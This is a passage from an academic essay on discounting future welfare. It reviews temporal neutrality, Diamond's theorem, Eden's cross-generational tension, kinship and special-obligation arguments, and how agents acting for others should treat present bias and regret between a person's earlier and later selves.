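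The objection is in one way stronger than the familiar complaint that utilitarians ask the rich to give away nearly everything. As Greaves notes, that sacrifice would benefit people poorer than the giver. Here the beneficiaries are future people, who will probably be richer than the giver.

One reply is to change the other assumptions. Dasgupta and others take the savings figure as evidence that η should be higher, since a high η means that an extra pound does little for a rich descendant. An η of 4 would bring the savings share down to a quarter. Simon Dietz and colleagues note that technical progress also lowers the share, because later people will then be better off whatever we save. Both points are sensible, but they make neutrality easier to accept only if η and the rate of technical progress turn out to be high enough.

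Cowen and Parfit instead separate what is good from what people must do. Someone can believe that a stranger's welfare in 2126 matters as much as their own and still deny that anyone has to give up two thirds of their income for it. This distinction works for people deciding about their own money, but it is less useful to a trustee, who would be imposing the sacrifice on present beneficiaries rather than making it.

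Parfit's other suggestion, which Broome endorses, fits the trustee better. If the problem is that some people would have to sacrifice too much, the agent should set a minimum level of welfare and let no generation fall below it. The rule is the same for every generation, so it is still neutral. Discounting protects present people much less reliably. In Broome's example, the money that would save one life today could be invested to save two in twenty years. At a 1% discount rate, the two later lives still count as 1.64, so the agent should let the first person die. The same rate would also give less weight to the welfare of people in 2300, even when helping them would require almost no sacrifice from us.

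The environmental economists David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya warned that low discount rates encourage long-term investment and so speed up growth, which can damage the environment that later people will depend on. Broome accepts that this may happen but blames incomplete accounting, since giving later people more weight cannot harm them if the agent counts pollution as well as the factories that cause it.

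### Futures without an end

Neutrality creates a mathematical problem if the future is infinite. One unit of welfare a year forever adds up to infinity, and so does two units a year. We can still rank these two futures, because the second is better in every year. It is harder to rank a future that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 against one that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, because the gap between their running totals switches between one and zero forever. Any constant positive discount rate removes the problem by making the totals finite, as long as annual welfare stays below some fixed ceiling.

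If the world lasts forever, there may also be no best plan. Broome imagines a stock of resources that does more good per unit the more slowly people use it. Halving the rate of use makes the stock last twice as long and reduces each year's benefit by less than half, so halving is always an improvement. Yet never using the stock would be the worst choice. Broome thinks that people in such a world would have to pick a plan that was good enough, and that this would result from their situation, not from a fault in neutrality.

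The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved theorems that make such worries precise. Diamond proved that no ranking of infinite futures can both treat all dates alike and be continuous, meaning that futures close to each other have nearby places in the ranking. Broome explains the conflict with a series of futures that spread one unit of welfare over more and more years. In the first future the unit arrives in the first year, in the second it is split equally between two years, in the third between three, and so on. The total never changes, so a neutral agent ranks these futures equally, and ranks them all above a future with half a unit now and nothing afterwards. But Diamond measured the distance between two futures by the largest gap at any single date, and on that measure the series approaches a future with no welfare at all. Continuity then requires the later futures in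 the series to rank near the empty one, below the one with half a unit.

Broome blames the measure, and I agree. It ignores the number of dates, so it treats a tiny benefit in each of a million years as almost no benefit. Lars Svensson later showed that a complete ranking can treat all dates alike and meet Diamond's and Koopmans's other conditions if the continuity requirement is weakened. More important in practice, Dasgupta pointed out that even someone persuaded by the theorems needs only some positive rate, however small. A rate with ninety-nine zeros after the decimal point would be enough, and it would not affect a choice between 100 units now and 150 in ten years.

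Humanity will also not last forever. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review, the expected length of the future is about 1,000 years, and an agent with no pure time preference gets a finite sum. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* similarly defends a small positive discount rate on welfare because some outcomes could cancel a benefit whatever model the planner uses. Broome would keep such risks out of the discount rate and count them separately. Beard and Kaczmarek call that mostly a dispute about words, as long as the rate includes only risks that the decision doesn't change. That condition matters because halving the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05% would double the expected future to 2,000 years, and an agent who had already fixed 0.1% into the discount rate would miss most of the gain.

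### Discounting without calling later welfare less valuable

Philosophers usually attack pure time preference as the belief that later welfare is worth less. An economist can reply that using the model doesn't require this belief, because δ is a number in a formula for ranking policies, and the formula may reflect many considerations besides how good each outcome is. Beard and Kaczmarek credit the philosopher Paul Kelleher with showing how the two disciplines misread each other here. They agree that it would be absurd to think present wellbeing is simply better, but find it just as absurd to suppose that this is the only possible reason to care less about later wellbeing. A parent doesn't think their own child's happiness is more valuable than a stranger's, but still has reason to care about it more.

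This defence clears economists of holding a silly view, but it doesn't justify a positive rate. They still need to say which consideration δ stands for and why it should grow steadily with time. Partiality towards nearer generations is the usual candidate. Without a reason, the effect on the people concerned is the same as before. With a positive δ, the formula treats moving one unit of welfare between two living people as neutral, but moving it from a living person to someone who will live in 2076 as a loss. That recipient could fairly ask why, and it wouldn't be an explanation to reply that nobody had called their welfare less valuable. Critics whom Greaves describes would rather keep an impartial measure of value and state any permission to favour ourselves as a separate principle. An agent acting for others has good reason to do the same, since it lets the beneficiaries see which part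 of the decision comes from partiality.

Support for neutrality is broader than economists' formulas suggest. Broome thought in 1994 that most economists who included a pure discount rate did so only for generality, since they could always set it to zero, and that more of them opposed discounting welfare than approved of it. He cited a 1979 book by Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal as a sustained defence of discounting welfare. Dasgupta had changed his position by 2008, and Greaves lists his work of that year among those that take impartiality as basic. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen finds broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate should be zero, but suspects that this agreement comes partly from neglecting the special reasons people have to care about those close to them. Greaves still describes theorists as divided.

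### Neutral between people, deferential within a life

An agent might hope to combine neutrality with deference by treating Ana and Ben as equals whenever they live, but letting Ana's 8% rate govern choices within her own life. The appeal comes from an idea that Cowen's 2001 paper starts with. Someone who will get a benefit in forty years has to wait for it, but someone not yet born isn't waiting for anything, so nobody is worse off for having had to wait longer to be born.

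Cowen then argues that the combination makes choices inconsistent over time. In his example, the year is 2000 and a government can choose between two policies that pay off in 2020. Safe disposal of nuclear waste would give 100 units to a person born in 2010, and old-age insurance would give 110 units to a person already alive. If people discount only while they are alive, the government should discount the 100 for ten years and the 110 for twenty. At 8%, the values are 46 and 24, so it should choose waste disposal. Even at 1%, waste disposal is better, by 90.5 to 90.1. But shortly before the benefits arrive, both people are alive and have equally long to wait, so the insurance is better. The government would then regret its choice, as it could have predicted in 2000.

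Cowen concludes that the discount rate must be the same within lives and between them. He thinks a positive rate makes no sense before a person's birth, so both rates should be zero. He doesn't deny that people prefer goods sooner, but he thinks differences in how much the goods would benefit them at each date can explain this without discounting welfare itself. He calls this only a prima facie case, and the blog post *Tyler Cowen's Philosophical Opus* quotes him later accepting impatience within a life but not across generations.

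The agent can hold that later position without the reversal by valuing each life as the person would at its beginning, then adding up the lives with equal weight. A benefit's weight then depends on the recipient's age, not on how far away the benefit is. Suppose the person already alive in Cowen's example was 20 in 2000. At 8%, a unit at age 10 counts as 0.46 and a unit at age 40 as 0.05. The agent prefers waste disposal in 2000 and still prefers it in 2020. The plan is now consistent, but it requires the agent to treat 110 units for a 40-year-old as mattering far less than 100 for a child.

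This conflict is easy to miss because most discussions treat generations as if they did not overlap. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2012), pointed out in *“Future generations” are already here* that they do, and thought this gave a knockdown argument for a zero rate. Suppose a government discounts welfare at 3% a year and generations are 25 years apart. It then gives the lifetime welfare of people over 50 about twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's, although all of them may be alive today. No utilitarian who counts living people equally could accept that. Many children alive now will also still be alive in 2100, so no date separates "current" people from "future" people.

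James Shearer, a reader of Quiggin's post, objected that a person of 50 has perhaps 25 years left and a person of 25 has 50, so even at a 3% discount rate the younger person's remaining life counts for about one and a half times as much. His figures are right, but Quiggin was comparing whole lives. If one of two equally good lives starts 25 years after the other, each stage of the later life gets about half the weight of the same stage of the earlier one at that rate.

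The argument has a more serious gap. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, notes that it depends heavily on people having no time preference about their own lives. If they do have one, an agent who respects it and also counts every generation equally ends up favouring the young. Eden supposes that people discount their own future at a rate p, and that a planner adds up their lifetime welfare and discounts later-born people at a rate q. The best ratio of an 80-year-old's consumption to a 20-year-old's in any year is then:

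((1 + q) / (1 + p))^(60/η)

If q equals p, the rate of impatience, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old should consume the same amount. If q is zero, p is 4% and η is 1, the 80-year-old should consume about a tenth as much as the 20-year-old. With p at 8%, the share falls to 1%. Impatient people, judging their lives from the start, would rather consume early. Shifting consumption to the young in every period therefore raises lifetime welfare, judged in this way, for everyone who comes afterwards, but it hurts those who are old when the policy begins. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on η as well as on impatience. With p at 4% and η at 10, the 80-year-old should consume 79% as much as the 20-year-old.

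The tension doesn't depend on these formulas. Eden shows it with a chain of equally good changes, starting from giving an extra dollar to someone who is old today. Let M be the number of dollars to a young person today that would be just as good. That young person would accept M times R dollars in old age instead, where R measures their own willingness to wait. So a dollar for today's old is as good as M × R dollars for the next generation's old. If the planner discounts consumption between the two groups of old people at a rate s over that interval, it follows that

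1 + s = M × R

Suppose people can save at 6% a year. A dollar saved at 20 becomes about $33 at 80, so someone who is content with their saving has an R of 33. If the planner discounts at 1.5% a year, the left-hand side is about 2.4 over sixty years. M is then about 0.07, so $7 for a 20-year-old does as much good as $100 for an 80-year-old. Eden's approximation gives $6.

An agent might want to value a dollar to the old and the young equally, ignore when people were born, and respect how people trade off their own early and late years. The first condition makes M equal to 1 and the second makes s zero, so R must be 1. The agent would then rather give someone $1.01 at 80 than $1 at 20, even if that person prefers the dollar at 20. The agent can therefore meet all three conditions only if people are not impatient.

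Eden sets out four options without choosing among them. The agent can favour the young, discount later generations, overrule people's own impatience, or give up the idea that one ranking of outcomes should guide every decision. Counting every unit of welfare equally, at every age and date, means overruling people's impatience, which is the only one of the four options that is full temporal neutrality. Its drawback is that it is paternalistic. Favouring the young avoids that objection only if a person's view of life at 20 has more authority than the same person's view at 80, when they receive the smaller share.

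This problem doesn't arise for an agent with a single living beneficiary, because the agent never has to compare the old with the young and can defer to the beneficiary's impatience without being unfair to anyone. But a pension fund or government that refuses to discount later generations cannot both give its members' impatience full weight and give its older members an equal claim.

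## The case for caring more about people nearer in time

One of Eden's four options is to discount later generations. An agent who does so owes those generations a better reason than their date of birth alone, and their more distant relation to the people deciding may be one. Parents may care more about their own child than about a stranger's, and if people alive today are more closely related to the people of 2050 than to those of 2250, perhaps they may care more about the people of 2050 too.

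Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. If your daughter is in pain, anyone has an agent-neutral reason to help her, but you also have an agent-relative reason, which your neighbours lack, because she is your child.

Economists suggested defending pure time preference with such reasons before philosophers took much interest in the idea. Mogensen said in a talk that Kenneth Arrow was perhaps the first to do so. Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference, but wrote in 2008 that this defense was the only ethical argument for it with "some traction".

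### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, develops the idea from ordinary beliefs about families. Most people think that parents may favour their children, and to some extent must. They may also favour their grandchildren, but less strongly, and their great-grandchildren less still. The next generation is made up of our children, nieces and nephews, and the one after that is made up of our grandchildren, so people alive now may give each generation less weight than the one before. Time matters only because people born later are usually more distant relatives. The argument works whether family ties depend on biology or on something else.

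Parfit dismissed this idea in less than a page, because he thought special relations make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen replies with the case of a runaway trolley, which a bystander can divert from five people onto one. Many people would divert it, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one person is the bystander's own child. This is a good reply to Parfit, but it shows only that we have extra reason not to harm our family. That extra reason doesn't reduce what we owe to strangers, so a government choosing where to store radioactive waste still owes the people of 2300 at least as much as it owes any stranger.

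Parfit's other objection was that we owe something even to complete strangers, and our distant descendants can't matter less to us than strangers do. Mogensen accepts this. Kinship adds to the claim that every person has on us, and when the addition fades, the ordinary claim remains. The weight of later generations should therefore fall towards a floor and not towards zero. A simple formula has this shape. Let a stranger's claim be 1, let k be the extra weight we give our own generation, and let f be the share of the extra that survives each generation. The weight of people n generations ahead, compared with our own, is then

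(1 + k·fⁿ) / (1 + k)

If k is 4 and f is one half, our children's generation gets 60% of the weight our own generation gets, our grandchildren's gets 40%, and no generation gets less than 20%.

At a constant yearly discount rate, the weight given to future welfare eventually falls below any positive minimum. At 1.5% a year, welfare 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710. Someone who accepts that weight because of kinship must also prefer a benefit to one of their own people over the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen calls this "an excessive degree of clan loyalty" and thinks the weight should probably never drop below 1/500. The comparison is useful because most people have firmer views about living strangers than about people 500 years from now.

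Kinship also gives no reason to discount between people who are equally unrelated to us. A Dane deciding whether to pay for clinics in Malawi now or flood protection there in 2090 is probably not related to anyone who would benefit. Kinship also can't give everyone the same rate, because each person has different relatives. Mogensen tries to solve both problems by treating humanity as the agent. In his example, Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki, and Zoya, a stranger to them all, are drowning. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save exactly two people. Neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to Zoya, yet it seems that together they have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have reason to put the next generation first, since its members are our children and no future person is a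 stranger to humanity as a whole.

The example makes shared partiality plausible for two mothers, but extending it to eight billion people is much harder. Mogensen admits that a parent's reason can't simply pass to a group, because a group that includes Kasei's parents is not itself Kasei's parent. He leaves open how the group acquires its reason. "The next generation" is also hard to pick out because, as John Q stressed, generations overlap. A baby born tomorrow may be one living person's daughter and another's great-granddaughter. Treating humanity as one family doesn't remove the floor. The philosopher Alex Dietz pointed out to Mogensen that we might have discovered living strangers on another planet, and that our failure to find any is no reason to discount our descendants more steeply.

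### Nearness in time as a special obligation

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and that it can require us to save the smaller number of people. Lloyd imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd consulted thought it right to disarm the first missile.

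Lloyd contrasts this view with four others that use time as a stand-in for something else. Mogensen's view uses kinship. Avner de-Shalit argues that people nearer in time belong more fully to our moral community. Duncan Purves argues that the later people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to our choices, which gives them some reason to be glad of those choices if their lives are worth living. The fourth is that later people may deserve less help because they will probably live longer or happier lives. Lloyd notes that these arguments justify discounting only to the extent that time correlates with the other factor. That is an advantage for an agent who serves others. An agent who discounts because later people are expected to be better off, for example, knows to stop if they turn out to be poorer than expected.

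Lloyd's own argument starts from a person's "region of moral concern", which at a given moment contains every event they could still affect. For the person in the bunker, that is roughly everything from now on. The region is almost the same for the first missile's victims, in five days' time, but for the second missile's victims it leaves out the next seventy years. The person in the bunker therefore shares with the nearer victims a large set of events that any of them might have a duty to influence. Lloyd suggests that sharing these possible duties creates a special obligation, as friendship or nationality does, and that the obligation grows with the overlap. Two people who need saving at the same moment have equal overlap with the rescuer wherever they are, so the argument gives no reason to favour people who are nearer in space.

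This relation probably cannot support much discounting. Mogensen finds that a similar tie, living through the same historical moment, is too weak to justify a discount rate that matters. Lloyd has not yet defined the degree of overlap, which is a problem if the future is unbounded, because both overlaps are then infinite. Only moral agents have regions of concern, so the argument gives no reason to save the nearer of two animals, or presumably of two newborn babies. The bunker case supports only a small discount, because any yearly rate above 0.26%, or any one-off reduction of more than a sixth, is enough to favour disarming the first missile.

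Lloyd also measures time from the choice to its effect, not to the recipient's birth. If the view covers ordinary benefits as well as rescues, it applies to benefits at different times in one person's life. An agent might then have to give someone 100 units now even though that person would rather wait ten years for 150. Favoring kin does not have this implication, because a daughter is just as closely related to the agent at both dates.

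Like Mogensen, Lloyd accepts a floor on the weight we give to future people, and the level of that floor can decide where a donor should give. Lloyd compares two uses of $3,500. Giving it to a malaria charity saves about one life. Spending it on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology adds 500 expected lives on the most favourable estimate, nearly all of them in the remote future. Assuming that creating a life is as important as saving one, the donor should reduce the biotechnology risk if the floor is above about 1/500 and give to the malaria charity if it is below. Mogensen thinks the weight never drops below 1/500, while Lloyd finds a lower floor reasonably plausible. Both rely on intuition for the number, so the theory doesn't settle the donor's choice.

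### A one-off reduction compared with a yearly rate

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) accepted that morality asks us to treat all generations alike, but denied that people must always comply in full. Drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he proposed that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight while counting later generations, or at least the distant ones, equally with one another.

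The table shows how much weight different policies give to the welfare of people not yet born, compared with that of people alive now. The kinship column uses the formula above, with k = 4, f = 1/2 and generations of 25 years.

| Years from now | One-off halving | Kinship with a floor | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 81% | 91% | 74% |
| 50 | 50% | 40% | 61% | 23% |
| 200 | 50% | 20% | 14% | 0.3% |

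The one-off halving is the harshest policy at ten years and the mildest at two hundred. It also gives all later generations equal weight, which an annual rate does not. Suppose a fund can give 100 units to people who will be born in fifty years or 150 to people who will be born in two hundred. Halving makes these worth 50 and 75, so the fund should choose the later group. At 1% a year they are worth 61 and 21, so it should choose the earlier one.

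Fifty years later, the earlier group will be alive and will count in full. The fund's managers will then compare 100 with 75 and want to reverse the plan. Present bias produces the same reversal in one person, but Mogensen thinks it more acceptable here. It is reasonable to expect one person to be consistent, but successive generations are different people with different loyalties. Lloyd gives the example of a man who sets up a charity to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia because his wife is an archaeologist. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die and that he will marry a cancer researcher. He has reason now to write a charter that nobody can change, although he will later have good reason to want it changed. That seems right about the man, but it gives less guidance to the people who run the charity after him, who have to decide whose loyalties to act on when each generation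 favours its own.

A one-off reduction in the weight given to later generations can also look like a yearly discount rate when judged by people's saving. No generation controls what later ones do with their inheritance, and each knows that the next will favour itself. Arrow, relying on a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, noted that generations in this position save roughly as they would under some constant discount rate. For example, suppose that wealth earns 4% a year, η is 2, and each 25-year generation counts all later ones at half. In a simple version of the model, each generation passes on 54% of its wealth, instead of the 61% it would pass on if every generation weighted all generations equally. A generation that discounted welfare at about 1.1% a year would also pass on 54%. An economist who inferred that rate from people's saving would conclude that they give welfare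 in 200 years about an eighth of its weight, when they actually give it half.

Arrow wanted to protect the present generation from ruinous saving, but giving future welfare less weight can't guarantee this. Rendall's "Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy" (2019) points out that enough beneficiaries will outweigh any fixed discount. He adapts a case from William Nordhaus, in which people could cut their consumption from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year to spare much richer people two centuries later a loss of $130 each. Even at a 4% discount rate, they would have to make the sacrifice if the later population were about 100,000 times as large. Rendall would let people refuse large sacrifices for those who will be much better off anyway, however many there are. This limits what people are morally obliged to do, while still giving everyone else's welfare nearly its full weight.

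### Social distance in place of time

Greene thinks economists have misidentified the attitude they are trying to model. On his account, impatience is mostly about our own experiences and the wait for them. Someone may prefer one cookie now to two in ten hours, but that preference would be much weaker if they were going to be unconscious for those ten hours. Nobody waits through the centuries between generations, so there is little reason to expect impatience over those spans. Greene returns to Cleopatra, whose second dessert will cause someone's death. It is hard to believe she would care whether the victim lived in 1522 or 2022, but she might give up the dessert to save a future queen and not to save a commoner.

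Greene and Sung could both be right. Sung holds that we also care more about other people's near future than about their distant future, but this compares earlier and later parts of one person's life. Voorintholt's small online survey of 138 people gives Greene some support. The respondents valued later welfare less, but distributed it differently among their own descendants than among future generations in general. Date alone would not explain that difference.

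Greene proposes that economists at least rename the pure rate of time preference an "estimate of social preference", and eventually replace it with a measured rate of social discounting. Psychologists already have a method. They ask a participant to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from first to hundredth. The participant then chooses between, say, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given rank. The researchers vary the amounts until the participant is indifferent, and repeat this for other ranks. The results usually fit a hyperbola:

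v = V / (1 + kN)

Here V is the amount the other person would receive, N is that person's rank, v is the amount for oneself that seems equally good, and k measures how fast generosity falls with social distance. This k is different from the k above. If a participant is indifferent between $50 for themselves and $100 for the twentieth person, k is 0.05. The formula then predicts that $100 for the fifth person is worth $80 to the participant, and $100 for the hundredth is worth about $17.

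Applying this to later generations requires ranking people whom nobody can list. Greene suggests that expected kinship could partly determine their rank, though other factors probably matter too. Most people would presumably feel about equally distant from strangers in 2200 and strangers in 2400. If so, the discount would look more like a one-off reduction than a yearly rate. The experiments also compare other people with oneself, but an agent who gets nothing either way needs only the ratio between the weights of two other people, which is 80 to 17 for the fifth and hundredth people on the list.

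Greene's account is persuasive as a description, but it makes the discount harder to justify to the people who lose by it. As Cleopatra's preference for queens suggests, social distance depends on rank as well as family, and it may also depend on race and religion. A health service would not give patients from an unpopular minority less weight because the public felt remote from them, so it can't give people in 2150 less weight for that reason either. Greene thinks a benefit of his approach is that it connects discounting with the debate about giving to distant strangers, where partiality has received much more scrutiny.

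### Whether an agent may use other people's partiality

A parent's reasons to favour a child don't automatically apply to someone who acts for the family. A professional trustee has the same relation to a grandchild alive today as to a great-grandchild who will be born in 2060, if both are beneficiaries. It would be a crime for the trustee to use the fund to favour their own family, and a machine has no relatives to favour. Governments have special duties to their citizens, which may justify favouring them over foreigners. But the citizens of 2100 will be citizens as fully as those of 2030, so these duties don't justify favouring earlier citizens over later ones.

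Lloyd's argument would give a trustee or an official their own reason to care more about people nearer in time, since every moral agent acts at some date. It would give a machine such a reason only if the machine is itself a moral agent. On the other arguments, the agent's partiality has to come from its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts.

An agent may sometimes favor people nearer in time because the person it acts for cares more about them. If a grandmother sets up a trust that gives her grandchildren first claim on the money, the trustee can carry out her wishes, as she could have done herself. Hiroko and Nadezhda could likewise hire a boatman to save their two children. A public lifeguard is in a different position, because the lifeguard is also there to protect Zoya. Similarly, if Pigou was right that the state is a trustee for the unborn, a government can't use living voters'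 affection for their own families as a reason to give the unborn lower priority.

Rendall's discussion of sacrifice supports a distinction between refusing a loss oneself and deciding who should bear it. In one of his cases, Britain's National Health Service can spare a patient called Bill a year of severe pain or spare ten million people a day-long migraine. It ought to treat the migraines, but a computer error leads it to choose Bill. Rendall thinks Bill may keep quiet about the error because the year of pain would be his own. The health service can't give that reason, and it would be justified in imposing the loss on a patient in Bill's position. Rendall also thinks a whole generation may refuse to impoverish itself for richer descendants. A government can therefore appeal to that permission when it speaks for its citizens, but not when it judges between them and future people.

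Even when an agent may act on its principals' partiality, it needs to know how partial they want to be. Mogensen notes that parents may buy their child an expensive present, in effect giving the child's welfare hundreds of times the weight of a poor stranger's. They may also buy a cheap one and donate the difference. Morality requires them to favour the child somewhat, but allows them to favour the child far more. An agent without further instructions should therefore apply only the partiality that is required, because its principals may not want to go beyond it. Suppose Ana's parents appointed the agent to help both Ana and Ben and said nothing more. It should give Ana her 100 units instead of giving Ben 150 only if her parents are obliged to give her welfare more than one and a half times the weight of his.

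## When a person's earlier and later selves disagree

Deferring to a beneficiary's wishes can be hard even when an agent acts for only one person and has no generations to weigh against each other. The person may want one thing this week and the opposite next week, and the agent then has to decide which wish to follow.

Suppose the beneficiary is present-biased and gives full weight to welfare today but a weight of 0.7 to welfare on any later day. The agent can give them 10 units today or 12 tomorrow. They ask for the 10, because 12 tomorrow is worth only 8.4 to them. A week earlier, when both days were still in the future, they valued the two benefits at 7 and 8.4, so they asked the agent to wait for the 12.

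The agent can't solve this by measuring the person's discount rate more carefully. Someone with a constant rate who took 10 today over 12 tomorrow would have to give a benefit a week away less than 28% of the weight of the same benefit today, and a benefit a year away almost none. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) makes the same point with a much weaker preference. At a constant rate, a person who cares just 1% more about today than tomorrow would care about 40 times as much about today as about a day next year, and nobody is that impatient. Noticeable impatience over a single day is therefore evidence of present bias, not of a high constant rate. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that credit-card borrowing mostly reflects the extra weight a person puts on the present, while saving for retirement mostly reflects the longer-run rate. An agent could learn both numbers from these choices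 and still not know which to use.

### Which wish the agent should follow

The simplest policy is to do whatever the person wants at the moment of acting, which here means giving them the 10. Economists often call a person at one date a "self", and this policy gives the present self all the authority. In its favour, a change of mind need not be irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, discuss the preferences an AI system might have, but their argument also applies to people. Two people can disagree without either being irrational, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves". However, an agent following this policy can't keep a promise. If the beneficiary says, "Next Monday, don't let me take the 10," the agent will agree today and still hand over the 10 on Monday if asked. People who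 know their own weaknesses often want help keeping to such plans.

O'Donoghue and Rabin would judge the choice as the person would see it well in advance, by raising the 0.7 to 1 and leaving the rest of the person's discounting alone. They call the result long-run utility, and it is higher if the person waits for the 12. This standard is attractive because the extra weight always goes to whichever day is today, and the person doesn't endorse it on any earlier day. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a standard, but expect them to settle on this one eventually.

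An older proposal applies the Pareto principle to the selves, so that one outcome is better than another only if some selves prefer it and none prefers the alternative. The principle can't rank the options in a single choice between 10 and 12, because waiting would make today's self worse off and other selves better off. It can rank some rules for a repeated choice. Suppose the beneficiary faces the same choice on three days in a row. On the first morning, taking the 10 every time is worth 24 (10 + 7 + 7), while waiting every time is worth 25.2 (three later payments of 12, each valued at 8.4). The later selves are also better off with waiting. Every self therefore prefers always waiting to never waiting, even though each morning the person would like to make an exception. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the Pareto standard and long-run utility often lead to the same conclusions.

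Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, are more reluctant to overrule people's choices. They count a choice as a mistake only if the person would choose differently in some other setting and has misunderstood the options or their consequences. The person who takes 10 over 12 understands both options. Calling this choice weakness of will assumes that what the person wants in advance is what they really want. They may instead endorse the aim they act on at the time, or have different aims in different situations. In either case, someone who criticizes the choice is disagreeing with the person's aims rather than correcting an error.

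Under Bernheim and Taubinsky's approach, the agent treats both of the person's choices as evidence and ranks two outcomes only if the person's informed choices between them never conflict. The agent therefore can't rank 10 units today against 12 tomorrow, but can rank 15 tomorrow above 10 today, because even the self who has to wait values the 15 at 10.5. When the alternative is 10 today, the choices conflict only if the later benefit is between 10 and about 14.3 units. Outside that range, the agent can act without favoring either self.

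Requiring choices to be informed still corrects some present-biased behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish people who foresee their changes of mind from people who don't. They describe someone who predicts hundreds of times that she will start a diet tomorrow, and never does. She is wrong about what she will do tomorrow. So if she would start today once she knew, her decision to put it off meets Bernheim and Taubinsky's definition of a mistake. Someone who eats cake knowing that she will never start the diet has not made this error.

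The long-run view seems to be an agent's best default when a choice recurs or when the person has asked in advance to be held to a plan. It is harder to defend when the choice is made only once and the person never asked for help. Even a request for restraint can be hard to recognize. For example, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe people who buy snacks in small packages although large ones are cheaper. These buyers may be trying to limit themselves, or they may wrongly expect each time that they won't want many snacks at home.

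The long-run view also removes only the extra weight on the present. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) applies this view to addiction, where the sight of a drug may briefly weaken a person's concern for the long run. The paper treats the evaluator's discount factor as separate from the person's own, which failures of self-control may distort. An agent who has dropped the 0.7 therefore still has to decide whether to use the steady rate that remains.

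### Regret in people who keep to their plans

Caplin and Leahy think that even a beneficiary who discounts at a steady 8% disagrees with their later self. Strotz's result, that people with a constant discount rate keep to their plans, covers choices still ahead of them but doesn't cover how they will feel about those choices afterwards. Caplin and Leahy call disagreement with one's past choices retrospective time inconsistency. The person in Greaves's example who regrets choosing Tuesday's doughnut has this problem.

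Consider a life with two periods, where u1 and u2 are momentary welfare in each. Let d be the discount factor the younger self applies to the future, and b the weight the older self gives to the past. The two selves value the whole life as follows:

Younger self: u1 + d·u2

Older self: b·u1 + u2

Suppose the younger self gives the future a weight of d relative to the present, and the older self gives the past a weight of b. The two selves rank every possible life in the same order only if b equals 1/d. If d is 0.9, b must be about 1.11, so the older self has to care more about the past than about the present. In a longer life, the older self must give more weight to a period the further back it is. Caplin and Leahy point out that a thirty-year-old would have to care more about an apple eaten at the age of three than about an apple today. With an 8% discount rate, the childhood apple would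 have to matter about eight times as much.

It is much more natural to think that people discount the past, as the bias towards the future in Parfit's hospital case suggests. Caplin and Leahy compare forgetting with death. People may discount the past because they no longer remember it, just as they may discount the future because they might not live to enjoy it.

Experiments mostly support Caplin and Leahy. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* describes studies by Greene and colleagues in which participants imagined an astronaut who gets one special meal on a long and otherwise bland mission. Most wanted a favourite meal to be in the future and a disliked one to be in the past. In a similar study, most preferred ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future. Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate did find that the usual preference for future rewards over past ones reversed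 when the rewards were small and distant in time. But Caplin and Leahy need only deny that the past becomes more important as it recedes, not show that it counts for less than the future.

Differences between people also suggest that the earlier and later selves disagree. If b were always 1/d, the people who discounted the future most steeply would care most about the past. But research summarized in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* found that people who discounted future rewards steeply tended to discount past rewards steeply too, and that smokers discounted both more than non-smokers did.

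Caplin and Leahy also cite a 1992 study in which people looking back on their lives most regretted not having spent more time on education. Education requires sacrifices early in life and brings rewards later, so a person who discounts the past would come to wish they had done more of it. This is weaker evidence, because older people have also learned what education was worth, and their regret may come from having been badly informed when they were young.

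The same reasoning applies to addiction. Suppose a habit gives 10 units of pleasure now and takes away 10.5 units later. With d at 0.9, the younger self counts that later loss as 9.45, and so takes up the habit knowing all the facts. If b is also 0.9, the older self values the past pleasure at 9 and the present loss at 10.5, and wishes they had never started. Some economists have modelled addiction as a rational, consistent choice, which seems to imply that addicts are better off for having had the option. Caplin and Leahy reply that the choice was best only from the younger self's point of view.

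### How much a compromise favours the later self

Standard economics judges a person's life by the younger self's valuation alone. Caplin and Leahy call this the "dictatorship of the present". They propose that a planner should give some weight to the person's view at every date, as governments do with the views of different citizens. If both selves in the two-period life count equally, their valuations add up to:

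(1 + b)·u1 + (1 + d)·u2

With d at 0.9, the weight on the later period relative to the earlier one depends on how much the older self cares about the past:

- If the older self doesn't care about the past at all (b = 0), the later period gets 1.9 times the weight.
- If the older self discounts the past as the younger self discounts the future (b = 0.9), both periods get the same weight.
- If b is 1/0.9, the later period gets 0.9 times the weight, and only then does the compromise match the younger self's own view.

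The compromise between a person's younger and older selves favours the later period more when people care less about the past, because an older self who ignores the past cares only about the later period, while the younger self cares about both.

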